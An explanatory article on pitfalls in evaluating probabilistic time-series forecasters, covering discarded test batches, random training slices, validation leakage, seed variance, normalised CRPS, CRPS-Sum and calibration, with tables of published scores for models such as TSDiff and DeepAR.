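This split solves several problems of the seven-window protocol. It gives everyone the same validation data, and its test periods include working days, weekends, public holidays and more than one season. The two Solar test periods start on the same day, but the long-horizon one continues to the end of the year. The split's weakness is the length of time between training and test data. If a model trains only on the first 70 per cent of Electricity, its training data ends on 6 February 2014, but its last forecasts are for December 2014.

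The windows in this protocol normally start one step apart, so they overlap heavily. Programs process these thousands of windows in batches to save time.

### The discarded last batch

The number of windows is rarely a multiple of the batch size, so the last batch is usually incomplete. Many published programs discard it with the "drop last" option. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for forecasting methods, examined the effect on ETTh2, a dataset from the long-horizon benchmark.

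Its test series has 2,880 steps, and the task is to forecast 336 steps from the previous 512. This gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows. A batch size of 32 produces 79 full batches and 17 leftover windows, which the program discards. Qiu and colleagues report the errors of three point-forecasting models for several batch sizes. For each size, the number of discarded windows is the remainder when 2,545 is divided by the batch size.

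| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

From the smallest batch size to the largest, the error falls by 17 per cent for PatchTST, 13 per cent for DLinear and 9 per cent for FEDformer. FEDformer has the lowest error at batch sizes of 1 and 32, but PatchTST has the lowest from 64 upwards, even though going from 32 to 64 removes only 32 more windows, or 1.3 per cent of the test set.

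Such a small share can have this effect because the discarded windows are always the latest ones, which are unusually hard on ETTh2. If the forecasts stay the same, PatchTST's error on the last 17 windows must average about 1.4, more than three times its overall error. On a dataset where the last windows are easy, the same fault would make the scores worse.

The long-horizon test set for Traffic has 3,413 windows at a horizon of 96 hours. With a batch size of 512, the program discards the 341 windows that start after 7 p.m. on 13 December 2016. The last remaining window ends on 17 December, so the test no longer includes Christmas.

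Qiu and colleagues consider discarding the last batch inappropriate unless all methods use the same strategy. A common batch size would make the methods comparable with each other, but Christmas would still be missing from the test. Scoring the incomplete batch avoids both problems and takes almost no computing time. Test entries could also be lost with the GluonTS copies. A program that processed Solar's 959 test entries in batches of 64 and dropped the last batch would lose 63 of them. Readers can rule this out if a paper reports how many entries it scored.

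## How does cutting series at random points affect comparisons?

Deep-learning forecasting models usually train on short slices cut from the series at random times. This slicing can change a model's scores even though the test windows stay the same, because it affects what the model trains on, how researchers tune it and how much past data it receives.

### From one series to thousands of slices

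Each Solar series has 7,009 training hours. If a network had to process a whole series before each change to its parameters, training would be slow and need a lot of memory, and the dataset would supply only 137 examples. Slices are shorter and far more numerous. Because they all have the same length, a program can also process many of them at once. Kollovieh and colleagues train their diffusion model TSDiff on such slices. For Electricity, the procedure is:

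1. Pick a series, such as one client.
2. Pick a cut point at random, such as 5 p.m. on 12 March.
3. Take the 336 hours before the cut as the context window and the 24 hours after it as the horizon.
4. Divide the slice by the mean absolute value of its context. If the client used 40 kW on average, a load of 60 kW becomes 1.5.
5. Repeat until there are 64 slices, then adjust the model's parameters to fit them better.

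Step 4 computes the scale from the context alone because the values in the horizon are unknown in a real forecast. Preprocessing that uses later values causes leakage. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) demonstrate this in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* with an artificial random walk, for which repeating the last value is the best possible forecast. They split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each one. The error was 3.12 when they split the whole series at once, including the test period, which is lower than the best possible forecast's error of 3.46. It rose to 5.65 when they used only the data available at the time of each forecast.

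### Nine draws per slice on Solar, 33 on M4

A series of n values contains n − L + 1 different slices of length L. With slices of 360 hours, each Solar plant has 7,009 − 360 + 1 = 6,650 slices, and the 137 plants have 911,050 in total. Kollovieh and colleagues train for 1,000 epochs of 128 batches with 64 slices each, which makes 8,192,000 draws, about nine per slice. The table shows the same calculation for the other datasets. The slices are 390 days long for Wikipedia, and every M4 series is counted as having the median length of 960 hours.

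| Dataset | Slices per series | Distinct slices | Draws per slice | Slices that fit without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6,650 | 911,050 | 9.0 | 2,603 |
| Electricity | 5,474 | 2,025,380 | 4.0 | 5,920 |
| Traffic | 3,642 | 3,507,246 | 2.3 | 10,593 |
| M4 (hourly) | 601 | 248,814 | 32.9 | 828 |
| Wikipedia | 403 | 806,000 | 10.2 | 4,000 |

An epoch here is a fixed 8,192 draws rather than one pass over the training data. Drawing as many slices as a dataset contains takes 111 epochs for Solar, 428 for Traffic and 30 for M4. The same setting of 1,000 epochs therefore draws each M4 slice 14 times as often as each Traffic slice, which gives a large model more opportunity to memorise M4.

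Slices that start an hour apart are almost identical, so the number of distinct slices overstates how varied the data are. For the same reason, missing about 10 per cent of the Traffic slices through random drawing does little harm. The last column is a better guide to how much separate data there is, though neighbouring Solar plants also share their weather. If the days in the Traffic file are still in shuffled order, each slice joins 15 unrelated days.

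The length of training also differs greatly between papers. TSDiff is trained for 128,000 parameter updates, one per batch. Salinas and colleagues train their copula model for 10,000 updates with batches of 16, and Alexandrov and colleagues use 5,000 for the neural networks in their GluonTS benchmark. If a paper gives only the number of epochs, readers can't compare its training length with these, because they also need the number of batches per epoch and the batch size.

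Random cut points also spread the training slices over all 24 starting hours. In the test, all the forecasts for a given dataset start at the same hour on Solar, Electricity and Traffic if the windows lie end to end. Only about 341,000 of TSDiff's 8.19 million training slices on Solar match the test's starting hour. A group could cut slices only at that hour, so that its model trains only on the task in the test. This might improve the score, but the model would probably be worse at forecasts that start at other times.

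### Which series supply the most slices?

Step 1 does not specify how to pick the series. A program can give every series the same chance, or it can give every cut point the same chance, in which case longer series supply more slices. The choice makes no difference on Solar, Electricity, Traffic and Wikipedia if all the series in each dataset have the same length. The copula paper suggests they do, since it lists a single length for each dataset. The choice matters on M4, where 169 series probably have 700 training hours and 245 have 960. If so, each shorter series contains 341 possible slices and each longer one contains 601.

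In the original DeepAR paper, Salinas and colleagues instead draw slices in proportion to DeepAR's scale factor, which is one plus the context average. A client with an average load of 9,000 kW therefore supplies about 900 times as many slices as one with an average of 9 kW.

| Sampling rule | Share of M4 slices from the 169 shorter series | Slices from a 9,000 kW client for each slice from a 9 kW client |
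|---|---|---|
| Every series equally likely | 41% | 1 |
| Every cut point equally likely | 28% | 1 |
| In proportion to the scale factor | Depends on the values | 900 |

If every Electricity client is equally likely to be sampled, a bakery influences the network as much as a large factory, because scaling brings their slices to a similar size. Drawing slices in proportion to each client's scale factor makes the network fit the factory better. This can improve the published score even if the forecasts for most clients get worse, because large clients also count for more in the normalised CRPS. The weighting has almost no effect on Traffic, because the scale factor is one plus the average occupancy. Sensors with averages of 0.02 and 0.10 have scale factors of 1.02 and 1.10, so the busier one supplies only 8 per cent more slices.

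Forecasting libraries have different defaults, so two groups can train the same architecture with different sampling rules simply because they use different libraries. Nixtla, the company behind NeuralForecast, describes sampling a group of series first and then sampling slices from that group. Darts by default bases the number of slices for every series on the longest one, so shorter series repeat some of theirs. GluonTS has a sampler that draws a chosen number of slices on average, which is one in example code reposted by Snyk. A single visit to a series can therefore produce no slice or several, and in *Add new samplers* on GitHub, a contributor proposes a version with a guaranteed minimum.

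### Short series and padding

Some models learn only from their errors on the horizon. If every slice must have a full context, the beginning of each series never serves as a horizon. On Wikipedia, a context of 360 days excludes the first 45 per cent of the 792 days. If the data start on 1 January 2012, the first day forecast in training is 26 December 2012, so page views during the London Olympics appear only as context. TSDiff avoids this problem because it learns to generate the whole slice, including the context.

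Padding allows earlier cut points by filling the missing part of the context with zeros. The DeepAR paper uses it so that a model can also train on series with little history. The model needs a marker that distinguishes these artificial zeros from real ones, and the scale must be calculated without them. Suppose a Wikipedia page has 60 days of history with an average of 1,000 views a day. Including 300 artificial zeros would lower the average to 167, so a day with 1,000 views would scale to 6.0 instead of 1.0.

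Without padding, short series may drop out of the training data. Antunes (2023), a NeuralForecast user with retail data, asked what happens to a series of 156 weeks if the context is also 156 weeks. Nixtla replied that he had to turn on padding for the library to use such series. In another exchange, Nixtla explained that padding also leaves room for validation data when the context and horizon together fill the whole series. Darts stops with an error if even the longest series is too short for one slice.

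M4 and Wikipedia are close to this limit. For an experiment with missing values, Kollovieh and colleagues withheld the last 360 hours or 390 days of the training data. They had to leave out both datasets because the remaining series were too short. A 700-hour M4 series would have had 340 hours left, less than one slice. Each Wikipedia page would have had 402 days left, enough for only 13 slices, all nearly identical.

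### How much of the past does each model receive?

Many models receive lagged values in addition to the context window, so the window's length does not fully describe their input. The copula model has a 24-hour context on hourly data, but at each hour it also receives the values from 1, 24 and 168 hours earlier. Over a whole forecast, its input covers 96 different hours, from the last two days and two days about a week earlier. TSDiff receives all of the last 336 hours, plus its own lagged values.

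Kollovieh and colleagues trained DeepAR either on real data or on artificial slices from TSDiff. They acknowledge that the lags of DeepAR and competing models reach far beyond the slices that TSDiff models. On Traffic, DeepAR's CRPS was 0.099 with real data and 0.129 with artificial slices. Part of this gap could come from the quality of the artificial data, but the models trained on real data also had longer lags and calendar information.

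The experiment with missing values gives some evidence of how much the older part of the context matters. It includes TSDiff-Cond, a version of TSDiff that receives the context as an input during training. Kollovieh and colleagues removed either the older or the more recent week of the 336-hour context and trained a separate model for each case.

| Dataset | CRPS, full context | CRPS, older week missing | CRPS, recent week missing |
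|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.338 ± 0.014 | 0.377 ± 0.017 | 0.376 ± 0.036 |
| Electricity | 0.050 ± 0.002 | 0.049 ± 0.001 | 0.065 ± 0.003 |
| Traffic | 0.094 ± 0.003 | 0.094 ± 0.005 | 0.123 ± 0.023 |

On Electricity and Traffic, losing the older week made no measurable difference, while losing the recent week raised the error by about 30 per cent. A model with one week of context is therefore probably at little disadvantage on these two datasets, at least if it resembles TSDiff-Cond. On Solar, the error rose by about 11 per cent whichever week was missing. However, the missing context may not be the only cause, because the models in the last two columns also trained without the final 360 hours before the test, the days most similar in season to the test week.

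Context length can also reverse the order of two models. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025), Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues tested six architectures on the long-horizon benchmark. Most papers on this benchmark give every model a context of 96 steps, but Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the context for each model, choosing from 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps, along with settings such as the learning rate and network size.

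The clearest reversal is on Weather, a dataset of 21 series with a value every ten minutes. The multivariate version of the Crossformer model clearly beats that of TimeMixer with a context of 96 steps, but TimeMixer is ahead with 336. Readers of a paper that tested only one of these lengths would have no sign that the winner depends on context length.

A fixed context of 96 steps also favours multivariate models over univariate ones, which forecast each series from its own past. Univariate models did best with 96 steps in only 11 per cent of cases, whereas multivariate models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55 per cent. A multivariate model can take information from other series instead of from the more distant past. With tuned contexts, the univariate versions beat their multivariate counterparts in 21 of 28 comparisons. Abdelmalak and colleagues also criticise an earlier paper that tried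 contexts of up to 3,600 steps for its own method but kept the baselines at 96.

These experiments measure the squared error of point forecasts, so they do not prove that rankings by CRPS on the GluonTS copies would change in the same way. But the mechanism does not depend on the score, because a model's predictive distribution has to be wider or less accurate if the useful information lies beyond its context and lags.

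A study comparing how well architectures use the same information should give every model the same past values, including lags. If the aim is to find which complete method forecasts best, the study should instead tune each model's context, with the same number of attempts for each. In either case, readers need to know the oldest value each model can use, which they can't work out from the context length alone.

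### When validation slices overlap with training slices

Random slicing offers a tempting way to get validation data. Researchers can cut all the slices first and then put a random tenth aside. This causes leakage, because the two parts can cover the same hours, as in the DeepAR paper. Take a series of 12 hours and slices with four hours of context and a horizon of two hours:

| Slice | Context | Horizon | Random assignment | Assignment by time |
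|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1–4 | Hours 5–6 | Training | Training |
| 2 | Hours 2–5 | Hours 6–7 | Training | Training |
| 3 | Hours 3–6 | Hours 7–8 | Training | Not used |
| 4 | Hours 4–7 | Hours 8–9 | Validation | Validation |
| 5 | Hours 5–8 | Hours 9–10 | Training | Validation |
| 6 | Hours 6–9 | Hours 10–11 | Training | Validation |
| 7 | Hours 7–10 | Hours 11–12 | Training | Validation |

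With random assignment, the model has to forecast hours 8 and 9 for validation, but it has already trained on hour 8 in slice 3 and hour 9 in slice 5. A model that memorises these values gets a good validation score without learning to forecast.

On the real datasets, practically every validation slice has this problem. With a horizon of 24 hours, a typical slice shares part of its horizon with 46 others from the same series. If each slice has a one in ten chance of going to validation, the chance that all 46 go there is 1 in 10⁴⁶. Setting aside whole series instead of slices does not solve the problem on Solar, because the plants used for training were under the same clouds as those used for validation.

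The remedy is to choose a date before cutting the slices. Training slices must end before that date in every series, and validation horizons must begin after it. Slices that meet neither condition, such as slice 3, go unused. The context of a validation slice may reach back into the training period, as it does in the final test. PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.data.timeseries* has a setting for the earliest time a forecast can start, which users can set to this date.

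If training data also follow the validation period, later training slices can contain validation values in their contexts, so the program has to leave out these slices too. Wenjie Zheng's *Source code for tscv._split* provides functions that leave a gap between the training and validation data for such cases.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that random assignment is valid for a model that forecasts from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's errors are uncorrelated. It then makes better use of short series than a split by time. But at horizons of 24 hours, even the best possible model has correlated errors, because an unexpected cold spell affects several hours in a row and neighbouring slices share most of these hours. Hewamalage and colleagues also consider random assignment unsuitable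 in most cases for recurrent networks such as DeepAR, because these carry information forward along the series.

### What does the ± sign measure?

A random seed is the number from which a program derives all its random choices. If researchers train a model three times with different seeds, it starts from different parameters and receives different slices each time. The figure after the ± sign measures how much the score varies across these runs.

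Kollovieh and colleagues fit a baseline linear regression to 10,000 random slices from each dataset. An exact formula gives the regression's coefficients, so only the choice of slices can make its score vary. The score is 0.039 ± 0.001 on M4 and 0.569 ± 0.021 on Solar, but 1.624 ± 1.114 on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia score probably varies so much because 10,000 slices are only about five per page, and a regression that minimises squared errors is sensitive to the few that contain a large spike. TSDiff draws about 800 times as many slices, so its results should depend much less on which ones are chosen.

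The seasonal naive forecast has a spread of 0.000 on every dataset because it involves no random choices, but its score on Solar would surely be different if it were tested on another week. Runs with different seeds use the same test windows, data version, code and tuned settings, so the spread doesn't measure how much the score depends on any of these.

DeepAR's scores on the hourly M4 series show how much results can vary beyond the variation measured by repeating runs with different seeds. Alexandrov and colleagues report 0.034 ± 0.004 over ten runs, while Kollovieh and colleagues report 0.052 ± 0.006. The two means differ by about five times as much as chance variation between seeds would typically produce. Likely causes include differences in code version, training length and settings. In the main comparison by Kollovieh and colleagues, DeepAR comes last and the best model scores 0.036,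 so the lower score would have put DeepAR first.

Even as a measure of variation between seeds, the figure is rough. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Some papers also leave it unclear whether the figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. Salinas and colleagues report 0.337 ± 0.024 for the summed Solar series in two tables, but call 0.024 a standard deviation in one and a standard error in the other. With three runs, a standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error.

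Averaging over more seeds does not guarantee that others can reproduce a result. Hewamalage and colleagues reran FiLM, a model for long-horizon forecasts, on exchange rates 720 days ahead. The original paper reports a mean squared error of 0.727, compared with 0.817 for repeating the last value. Using the published code, they ran five trials, each averaged over five seeds, and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491, all worse than repeating the last value. They attribute the published result to chance. But it is almost four standard deviations below the average of their trials, so an unrecorded difference in code or settings is at least as plausible.

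## How is the score computed, and which series decide it?

The CRPS that papers report is an approximation, divided by the sum of the absolute observed values. Because of this division, large electricity clients and popular Wikipedia pages affect the score far more than small clients and less popular pages.

### From samples to one number

Kollovieh and colleagues scored TSDiff with the GluonTS code, which works like this:

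1. The model draws 100 samples for every series and every step of the horizon.
2. The program sorts the samples and reads off nine quantiles, at the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
3. It computes the pinball loss of each quantile and doubles it.
4. For each level, it adds up the losses over all series, test windows and steps, and divides the total by the sum of the absolute observed values.
5. It averages the nine results.

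With K levels κₖ, predicted quantiles qᵢₜ and observed values yᵢₜ for series i at step t, the formula is

normalised CRPS = (1/K) Σₖ [ 2 Σᵢ Σₜ L(κₖ, qᵢₜ(κₖ), yᵢₜ) ] / Σᵢ Σₜ |yᵢₜ|.

The levels stop at 0.1 and 0.9, so the average leaves out the outermost quantiles, which usually have the smallest losses. This makes the result slightly too high for forecasts that have some spread, but not for point forecasts. Suppose a client's load turns out to be 60 kW:

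| Forecast | Exact CRPS | CRPS from nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Anything from 45 to 55, equally likely | 8.33 | 8.67 |
| Anything from 40 to 60, equally likely | 6.67 | 7.33 |

If a forecast is a normal distribution and the outcomes follow it, the nine levels give an average score 9 per cent above the exact CRPS. Ten levels at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would give one less than 1 per cent above it. Salinas and colleagues used ten levels in their copula paper but describe them only as equally spaced. If they used these ten, the same forecasts would score about 8 per cent lower than with the nine levels.

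The number of samples matters less. In theory, scoring M samples from a calibrated forecast instead of the full distribution raises the expected CRPS by a factor of 1 + 1/M, or 1 per cent for 100 samples. Salinas and colleagues used 400 samples and also tested other numbers. Increasing the number from 100 to 600 lowered the average CRPS from 0.272 to 0.271 for the copula model and from 0.52 to 0.50 for a variant. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on a normal distribution with a known CRPS. With more than 20 levels, about 500 samples were enough for a very good approximation.

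The formula in a paper does not always match the scores it reports. Tomar and colleagues define CRPS without dividing by the observed values, yet on Solar they report 0.388 for a model with a mean absolute error of 14.7 megawatts. A CRPS in megawatts would be close to 10, so they must have rescaled it. *Differencing the Diffusion Trajectory toward Uncertain Components for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also uses nine levels, but divides by the number of values instead of their total size. Readers can't compare its scores with normalised ones, even though both are called CRPS.

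### A factory and a bakery

Suppose Electricity had only two clients, a factory that uses 9,000 kW on average and a bakery that uses 9 kW. Model A forecasts the factory's use slightly better, and model B forecasts the bakery's use much better.

| | CRPS, factory | CRPS, bakery | Total divided by total load | Average of the two clients' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 kW (5% of load) | 4.5 kW (50%) | 0.050 | 0.275 |
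| Model B | 540 kW (6%) | 0.9 kW (10%) | 0.060 | 0.080 |

Model A wins on the usual score. Even a perfect forecast for the bakery would lower model A's score by only 0.0005. Model B wins easily if we instead divide each client's CRPS by that client's load and average the results.

The usual score is also an average of the clients' own scores, but a weighted one:

normalised CRPS = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is client i's CRPS divided by its own load, and wᵢ is its share of the total load. The factory's weight is 99.9 per cent.

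The real dataset has 370 clients, so no single one dominates to this extent, but a few values still account for much of the error. One of Tomar and colleagues' models has a mean absolute error of 62 on Electricity and a root mean squared error of 519, a ratio of 8.4. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the ratio is higher when the errors are more concentrated. It would be the same if about five clients had equally large errors and the others had none. For the same model on Solar, the ratio is only 1.9.

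The better weighting depends on the purpose. If each kilowatt-hour of error costs an electricity company the same amount, the factory's errors should count for more. A researcher who wants to know whether a method works for most clients should give every client the same weight.

Dividing by each client's own load leaves the score undefined for a client that uses nothing during the test. It also makes the score improper, meaning that a forecaster can get a better expected score by stating probabilities other than the true ones. Suppose a client will use either 50 or 100 kW, each with probability one half. Dividing by the outcome gives errors at 50 twice the weight, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a probability of two-thirds for 50. Dividing by the client's average load in the training data, or by the naive forecast's error there, keeps the score proper because neither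 depends on the outcome.

### Nights and spikes

If a Solar forecast is exactly zero at night, the dark hours lower the CRPS averaged over all hours but don't change the normalised CRPS. For example, a plant might have 12 dark hours and 12 daylight hours, an average daylight output of 30 megawatts, and a forecast with a CRPS of 12 megawatts in each daylight hour. The dark hours add nothing to the numerator or the denominator of the normalised CRPS, so it is 144/360 = 0.40, the same as for the daylight hours alone. Dividing by the number of hours instead gives 144/24 = 6 megawatts, which is half the daylight figure and makes the forecast look twice as good.

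The dark hours do worsen the score of a model that can't predict exactly zero. If its night forecast is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts, each dark hour adds 0.12 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. The score rises from 0.400 to 0.404.

Clouds reduce the denominator too. If two test weeks have the same errors in megawatts, the cloudier one has the higher normalised CRPS.

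On Wikipedia, a single day can decide a page's score. Suppose a page gets 1,000 views on 29 days, with a CRPS of 100 on each, and 50,000 views on the last day, which the model did not predict. The spike adds about 49,000 to the numerator and 50,000 to the denominator, so the page's score rises from 0.10 to 0.66. The page also gains weight in the dataset's total, because the spike makes its views in the test window 2.6 times as high.

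### Published scores, 2023 and 2026

The first nine rows of the table come from Kollovieh and colleagues' 2023 comparison. TSDiff-Q is the version of TSDiff steered towards particular quantiles during forecasting, and TSDiff-Cond receives the context during training. ARIMA and ETS are classical statistical methods, Transformer and CSDI are neural networks, and Linear is a regression on the context window. The last two rows come from Omari and colleagues' 2026 tests of TSDiff and a larger DeepAR.

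| Model | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | M4 (hourly) | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.512 | 0.069 | 0.221 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| ARIMA | 0.545 | – | – | 0.044 | – |
| ETS | 0.611 | 0.072 | 0.433 | 0.042 | 0.715 |
| Linear | 0.569 | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.039 | 1.624 ± 1.114 |
| DeepAR | 0.389 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.231 |
| Transformer | 0.419 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.040 | 0.214 |
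| CSDI | 0.352 | 0.054 | 0.159 | 0.040 | 0.289 |
| TSDiff-Cond | 0.338 | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.039 | 0.218 |
| TSDiff-Q | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.221 |
| TSDiff (2026) | 0.402 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.034 | 0.211 |
| DeepAR, larger (2026) | 0.371 | 0.047 | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.227 |

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zero for every value scores 1, because its error equals the observed value. The linear model's average score on Wikipedia is above 1, so it is worse than a forecast of zero visits to every page.

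The 2026 rows show little progress since 2023 for these two models. TSDiff's scores on Electricity and Traffic are almost unchanged, and its score on Solar is worse. The larger DeepAR beats the 2026 TSDiff on Solar, Electricity and Traffic, so TSDiff's earlier lead on Electricity may have come partly from the earlier DeepAR being smaller.

Other recent papers report very different scores for the same model. *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists TSDiff at 0.568 on Solar, 0.111 on Electricity and 0.189 on Traffic. If the test data are the same, TSDiff would be worse on Solar and Electricity than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's values. A new model could then beat TSDiff by a wide margin and still be worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

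Matching scores don't always confirm a result, because they may come from one experiment reported twice. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* gives the same DeepAR scores as Kollovieh and colleagues on all eight datasets, down to the last digit of every standard deviation. Independent training runs would almost never do this, so the row is surely a copy. Similarly, *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) and *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows* give identical means and standard deviations for TSDiff on all four ETT datasets, which record the state of electricity transformers.

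### What is a fair baseline?

The seasonal naive and linear models predict a single value per step, with no estimate of uncertainty, so their CRPS equals their absolute error.

We can calculate this handicap for normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The best point forecast has an expected absolute error of σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ, while the correct normal distribution has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.56σ. Adding the right uncertainty therefore lowers the exact score by 29 per cent without moving the centre of the forecast. With nine levels, the reduction is 23 per cent.

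The third column below applies this 23 per cent to the naive forecast. The result is hypothetical because it assumes normal errors and the right width for every value. The fourth column gives the best result from four variants in which Kollovieh and colleagues used TSDiff to refine the naive forecast in 20 small steps. This refinement can change the forecast's centre as well as its width.

| Dataset | Seasonal naive | With ideal normal spread | Refined by TSDiff | DeepAR (2023) |
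|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.512 | 0.396 | 0.480 | 0.389 |
| Electricity | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Traffic | 0.221 | 0.171 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| M4 (hourly) | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Wikipedia | 0.410 | 0.317 | 0.339 | 0.231 |

Giving the naive forecast an ideal spread would by itself remove nearly all of DeepAR's lead on Solar and Electricity. DeepAR would stay well ahead on Traffic and Wikipedia, so it must also predict the level of those series better. The Solar figure is probably too optimistic, since errors caused by clouds are not normally distributed and the refinement only reached 0.480.

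The penalty for giving only a point forecast is clearest on M4. The linear model scores 0.039 without any uncertainty, and only TSDiff-Q does better in the 2023 comparison. When Kollovieh and colleagues refined the linear forecasts with TSDiff, the score fell to 0.032, below that of every model in their main comparison. DeepAR's loss to the naive forecast on M4 is also worse than it looks, because the naive forecast won without giving any uncertainty.

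A simple way to give the naive forecast some spread is to add its past errors to it. Suppose a client used 50 kW at 6 p.m. yesterday, and on five earlier days its load at that hour differed from the day before by −6, −2, 0, 1 and 7 kW. Adding these differences to 50 gives five samples for today: 44, 48, 50, 51 and 57. A real baseline would use several weeks of errors and replace negative samples with zero. For the second day of M4's horizon, it would use differences over two days, which are usually larger. On Traffic, a second version should repeat the value from a week earlier, to match the day of the week.

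Classical methods that produce distributions are another option, but not always a strong one. ETS beats the naive forecast on M4 but has almost twice its error on Traffic. *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Borchert, Salinas and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 methods on 44 datasets by normalised CRPS. Among 25 entries, which include combinations of models, the average rank was 9.9 for DeepAR, 13.9 for ARIMA, 15.5 for ETS and 19.9 for the seasonal naive forecast. The best deep-learning model beat the best classical one on 40 of the 44 datasets. Neural networks therefore have an advantage, but comparing them only with the naive forecast exaggerates it. ARIMA is slow, taking on average about 31,000 times as long as the naive forecast to produce its predictions.

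Neural baselines also need to be tuned as carefully as the models they are compared with. Kollovieh and colleagues ran DeepAR with recommended settings, but used validation data to choose TSDiff-Q's guidance strength for each dataset from four values. Changing a baseline's settings can matter a lot. On Solar, Omari and colleagues' larger DeepAR scores 0.371, compared with 0.429 for their standard version.

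### Scoring the sum of all series

Some papers report CRPS-Sum, which Salinas and colleagues introduced in the copula paper. For each time step, the program adds up the first sample of every series, then the second, and so on. It then scores these samples of the total against the observed total. Unlike the ordinary CRPS, CRPS-Sum can show that a model has misjudged the dependence between series.

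CRPS-Sum is proper but not strictly proper, since any two forecasts with the same distribution for the total get the same score. Koochali and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with two dummy models of eight exchange rates. The first predicts the average of the eight latest rates for every currency, and the second predicts each currency's own latest rate. Both add a little noise.

| Model | CRPS-Sum | CRPS |
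|---|---|---|
| Copula model | 0.0070 | 0.0092 |
| Average rate for every currency | 0.0049 | 0.4425 |
| Each currency's latest rate | 0.0048 | 0.0077 |

The first dummy is useless for any single currency, but its errors cancel in the total because eight times the average is the sum of the latest rates. This is a flaw in using CRPS-Sum as the only score. The second dummy is weaker evidence against CRPS-Sum because it also beats the copula model on CRPS and on the energy score, a multivariate relative of CRPS, so it forecasts these exchange rates better.

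Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-Sum hardly responds to errors in the predicted correlation when the series are positively correlated. This is because the sum of two series with variance 1 and correlation ρ has variance 2 + 2ρ. If a model predicts a correlation of 0.6 when the true value is 0.8, the standard deviation of the sum is only 6 per cent too low, but if it predicts −0.6 when the true value is −0.8, the standard deviation is 41 per cent too high. Neighbouring solar plants are positively correlated, so CRPS-Sum is least sensitive to such errors on datasets like Solar.

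Models can also rank differently by the two scores on these datasets. Salinas and colleagues tested two variants of a network on Wikipedia. The variant with a copula had the better CRPS (0.247 against 0.379), but the variant that only rescaled its inputs had the better CRPS-Sum (0.133 against 0.241).

CRPS-Sum is still in use. *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* computes it from 100 sample paths, and Jiang and colleagues report it, multiplied by 100, for their model TimePre. Divided by 100, TimePre's scores are 0.398 on Solar, 0.032 on Electricity, 0.118 on Traffic and 0.061 on Wikipedia. The GluonTS version of the 2019 copula model scored 0.404, 0.027, 0.050 and 0.055. If both used the same copies of the data, the older model is better on every dataset except Solar, but Jiang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

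Some scores labelled CRPS may be CRPS-Sum. Tomar and colleagues' best CRPS on Electricity is 0.023, which is about half of Omari and colleagues' best score of 0.045 and very close to the 0.022 and 0.024 that Salinas and colleagues' two best models reached on CRPS-Sum. The most likely explanation is that Tomar and colleagues scored the total load of all 370 clients, in which many of the individual errors cancel.

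## Does a low CRPS mean that a forecast is calibrated?

No, a calibrated forecast can have a worse CRPS than one whose intervals are much too narrow, if the second has slightly smaller errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the classical method ARIMA ranked first on blood-glucose data by normalised CRPS, which they call weighted quantile loss, but not by a direct measure of calibration. Earlier researchers had taken low scores of this kind as evidence that their models were well calibrated.

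### What "calibrated" can mean

The simplest check is whether about 90 per cent of the loads fall inside the 90 per cent intervals that a model gives for every client and hour. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that papers on conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using held-out data, use "calibration" in this sense.

A forecast can have the right coverage for one prediction interval and the wrong coverage for another. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre in the north-western United States. Interval widths and scores are in metres per second.

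| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value plus past errors | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive model | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching model | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The regime-switching model has the best CRPS by a clear margin but the least accurate 90 per cent interval. The autoregressive model has the most accurate 90 per cent interval, but its 50 per cent interval is too wide.

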